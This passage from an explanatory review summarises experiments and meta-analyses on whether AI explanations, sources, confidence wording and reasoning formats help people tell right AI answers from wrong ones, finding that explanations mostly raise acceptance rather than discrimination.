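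The exam participants saw the AI's answer as well as the arguments, while participants in Si and colleagues' study saw only the arguments, so they had to pick a side. In 42% of the reasons they gave, they said they had compared the strength of the two sides. In another 27%, they noted that both sides had reached the same verdict. GPT-3.5 sometimes conceded the point it had been told to dispute, which gave participants a useful clue. A newer model might argue the wrong side more skilfully, which would remove that clue.

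### Sources and evidence

Wikipedia passages misled people less than explanations did but took much longer to read. Most chatbots offer links instead of passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which gave wrong answers half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with three links to real and mostly accurate sources, or with both.

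| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Discrimination is negative in the top row because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers therefore sounded more believable than the right ones. Explanations again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference).

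Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people got 37.0% of answers right if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% if they had links but ignored them and 19.5% if they had no links. Even after clicking, they went along with the wrong answer more often than not. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. For each of eight claims from fact-checking websites, their 208 participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The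 researchers expected the explanation of certainty to reduce overreliance by pointing out conflicts in the evidence.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences were in the expected direction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect (p = 0.16). Discrimination was between 0.37 and 0.39 in all three groups. Explaining uncertainty may also be a good idea that was poorly carried out here. In one explanation, participants read that the AI was less certain because the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants called such explanations contradictory and confused.

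Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people without an explanation and 55% and 57% in the two groups with one, so explanations replaced some of the checking. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because everyone had the evidence. Choosing "more research" also carried no penalty, which made it easier to reject a wrong verdict than in the other experiments.

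### Contradictions, gaps and planted errors

Contradictions in an explanation sometimes reveal that the answer is wrong. The explanation for one of Theta's wrong answers put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly overruling an explanation, at 41%.

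In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues inserted the errors themselves. Each of 800 people read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour shown in a picture and described in a short text was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
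| Missing a step or fact | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Contains invented details | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common in the reasoning of six models the researchers examined. A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. Some of those reports were false alarms about sound reasoning, so part of the drop may have been an improvement.

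Park and colleagues conclude that people judge reasoning mainly by whether they agree with the verdict. But agreement fell clearly when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made-up information, so people also considered the content. They knew to look for errors because the researchers asked about them directly.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts, and most participants could presumably check the steps. With plain step-by-step solutions, participants found 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound solutions. When GPT-5 set out a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound solutions. Slightly more people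 preferred the format with a plan (13 against 11).

Each person judged only one solution in each format for errors, so these percentages rest on a few dozen judgements at most. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two formats and not in the plain one, so the plain format's test was different and perhaps easier. Still, unlike most of the exam participants, a reader who can follow each step has a real chance of finding a faulty one.

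### Longer answers and greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. They measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a random right answer than to a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which people did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information it held about which answers were right.

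In a further experiment, the researchers gave some answers only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" (a median of 9 words), some a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words, and some a long one of about 64 to 115. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone). Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so people couldn't use them to judge whether an answer was right.

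Length can't fully explain the results of the exam study. The summaries and the one-sided arguments were both limited to 250 words, but people accepted 65% of right answers with the summaries and 75% with the arguments. A text that argues for an answer seems to persuade people more than one that reports the steps, just as reasons made false headlines more believable.

When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely. A designer could produce this match on purpose, but the researchers only simulated it by selecting data.

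Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

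## How often explanations help across many experiments

Explanations helped people in mazes and made false headlines more convincing, but individual experiments can't show which outcome is typical. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers first put each result on a common scale:

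standardised effect = (average score with explanation − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as in one experiment described below, an effect of 0.09 is a difference of about one percentage point.

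### The average benefit over the AI's answer alone

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) started with 393 articles and could use nine. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used 27. Both papers covered classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and compared separate groups of people.

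| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation instead of answer alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Comparisons | 11 | 68 |
| Participants | 999 | 7,706 |
| AI with explanation instead of no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The two averages for explanations are almost the same, but only the later one is statistically significant, because it includes far more people. People do much better with an AI's answer and explanation than with no help, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the answer.

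Even the small benefit found in the later analysis may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants being excluded after the experiment had begun. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The low-risk group also includes studies whose only flaw was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance.

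The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide intervals for the last two.

Explanations can still help or harm in particular settings when their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. If effects follow the bell curve that their model assumes, explanations would improve accuracy in roughly six settings out of ten and reduce it in the other four. This split is rough because nine articles are too few to measure precisely how much effects vary. In Haag's larger collection, most of the variation came from five unusual results, and without them the average was still only 0.10. The line through a maze is therefore better seen as an exception than as a typical explanation.

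The average also can't show whether explanations inform people or just persuade them. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by d percentage points. In a two-choice task with an AI that is right a share a of the time, the formula for final accuracy gives

change in accuracy = d·a − d·(1 − a) = d·(2a − 1)

If an AI is right 75% of the time, people who accepted its advice two percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would raise their accuracy by one point. That is about the size of the pooled benefit from explanations, and people would be no better at spotting the AI's errors.

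### Two typical experiments

In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. They did make people more inclined to accept the AI's advice. The explanations came from an AI or from human experts, and some supported only the AI's first choice while others covered its top two. Schemmer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

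*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a possible reason for such results. It re-analyses two earlier studies to examine how much an explanation could add to what people already know. In one study, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did with reviews. Those explanations contained little useful information that people lacked, so a large improvement was unlikely.

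The second typical experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Alufaisan and colleagues, took place in January 2020. Each of 300 Mechanical Turk workers predicted either whether real people earned a high income or whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Some workers had no AI, others saw the AI's answer, and others saw the answer with a rule that explained it. Each worker practised on 10 cases and then judged 50 more, learning after each one whether they had been right.

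On the income task, the AI was right about 84% of the time. Workers did better with its answer than without it, but adding the rules didn't help significantly more (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the AI was right about 69% of the time, and workers alone were right 64% of the time. Neither the AI's answer nor the rule helped them significantly.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. Each worker saw a different random set of cases, so the AI was more accurate for some workers than for others, and this difference accounted for 28% of the variation in the workers' own accuracy. Workers followed the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly improve their ability to do this. Only 14 of the 200 workers with AI help were more accurate than the AI. Of those, 10 worked without explanations and 4 worked with them.

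Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that extra information may not help because people can use only so much of it, and they cite the overload explanation from the apartment experiments. Their own data give little support for overload, since workers did not take significantly longer to decide when they also had a rule to read. The workers may have ignored the rule.

Alufaisan and colleagues planned their study to detect a medium effect, so their claim that the null result was not due to a lack of statistical power holds only for effects of a reasonable size. A simple two-group experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, and they had 100. Most single experiments on explanations are far too small to distinguish a tiny benefit from none.

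### People with AI against the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people with AI help outperform both people alone and the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

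The second figure can be negative even when the AI helps people a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's scores by 14 points, but the result counts as a loss because the AI alone scored 4 points higher. In the same researchers' test with bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (−0.54).

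Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. But this part of the analysis compares experiments with and without explanations, which may also have differed in task, participants and AI. Haag's comparison of groups within the same experiments is better evidence, and it supports a similar conclusion.

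### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only 10 papers gave such feedback. Without it, people can't discover which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

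In a version of the paper from August 2026, the researchers compared people who had AI help with the better of people alone and AI alone:

| People saw explanations and | Results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference is large, but the positive figure comes from few results and could easily be zero. No study in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, workers received feedback on all 60 cases, and the explanations still brought no measurable benefit. Perhaps the rules used as explanations didn't reveal which answers were wrong, in which case practice would not have helped.

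### What limits the pooled evidence

These averages exclude many experiments that lack a suitable comparison group. Haag's analysis excluded 82 articles, three times as many as it kept, because they had neither a group working without AI nor a group shown only the AI's answer. It also left out experiments that tested the same people under several conditions, asked people to predict the AI's output (forward simulation), or showed explanations only after a task. The averages therefore describe one common kind of experiment and don't measure every way an explanation might help.

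The pooled figures also provide little evidence about the explanations people now see most. Haag's analysis covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, but not language models' written explanations or reasoning traces. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023. A fluent paragraph may well persuade people more than a bar chart does, as it did with skin images, and the pooled figures can't rule this out.

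The participants and tasks in these experiments are often unlike those in real work. Many studies use online workers who have no stake in the decision. The tasks in Lai and colleagues' survey include guessing the number of jellybeans in a picture and choosing medicine for aliens. Such made-up tasks let researchers control what people know beforehand, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real decisions.

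Researchers also often choose how many of the AI's answers are wrong, and the loan example in the first section showed that this choice alone can determine whether an explanation seems to help. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy explained differences between studies, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or the reported values were too similar.

Selective publication could also distort the averages. If researchers publish small studies mainly when the results are good, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Haag found no sign of this pattern. In a preprint of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues also found none in their main comparison. They did find it when comparing people with AI to people alone (p = 0.002), so the benefit of 0.64 may be too high. Such tests can miss unpublished results, especially if large studies with disappointing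 outcomes also went unpublished.

### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

Instead of running a full decision experiment, researchers can ask people how good an explanation is or have them predict the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In the proxy task, which stood in for the real decision, people predicted what an AI would decide about the fat content of a meal in a photograph. In the real task, people decided for themselves whether the meal exceeded a threshold, such as 30% fat.

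Haag reports that people made better decisions with explanations than with the AI's answer alone, and that examples of similar meals helped them detect the AI's errors. But Alufaisan and colleagues report that success at predicting the AI did not necessarily go with good decisions. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) report in *Perceived System Predictability* that people could prefer and trust one version of the system even when they performed worse with it.

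A proxy task can mislead because people can predict what an AI will say without knowing whether it is right, as the apartment experiments also found. Another weakness of ratings is that people can mistake ease for understanding. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of university teaching in which students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because the active classes took more effort.

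Schuff and colleagues tested whether people who feel they can predict an AI actually can. They developed a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", and gave it to 200 people who worked with an AI that judged the sentiment of texts. They varied whether people saw explanations and how random the AI's answers were.

| Change to the system | How predictable it felt | How well people predicted it |
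|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | Changed | No detectable change |
| Adding randomness | No detectable change | Worse |

The ratings still contained some information. People who felt they could predict the AI did tend to predict it better, whereas people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. A specific question about predictability may therefore be more useful than a general one about trust. But a designer who used the predictability question to compare two versions of a system could still mistake a change in how predictable the system feels for a change in how well people understand it.

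People's sense that they understand an AI may also affect their decisions in opposite ways. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, either with or without feature attributions. They measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The attributions made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more of these switches.

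The researchers randomly assigned the attributions, but not people's trust or sense of responsibility. People who trust AI may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the experiment can't show that trust caused the switches. It does suggest that a single transparency rating is hard to interpret, because the same high score could come from someone who is checking the AI more carefully or someone who has stopped checking it.
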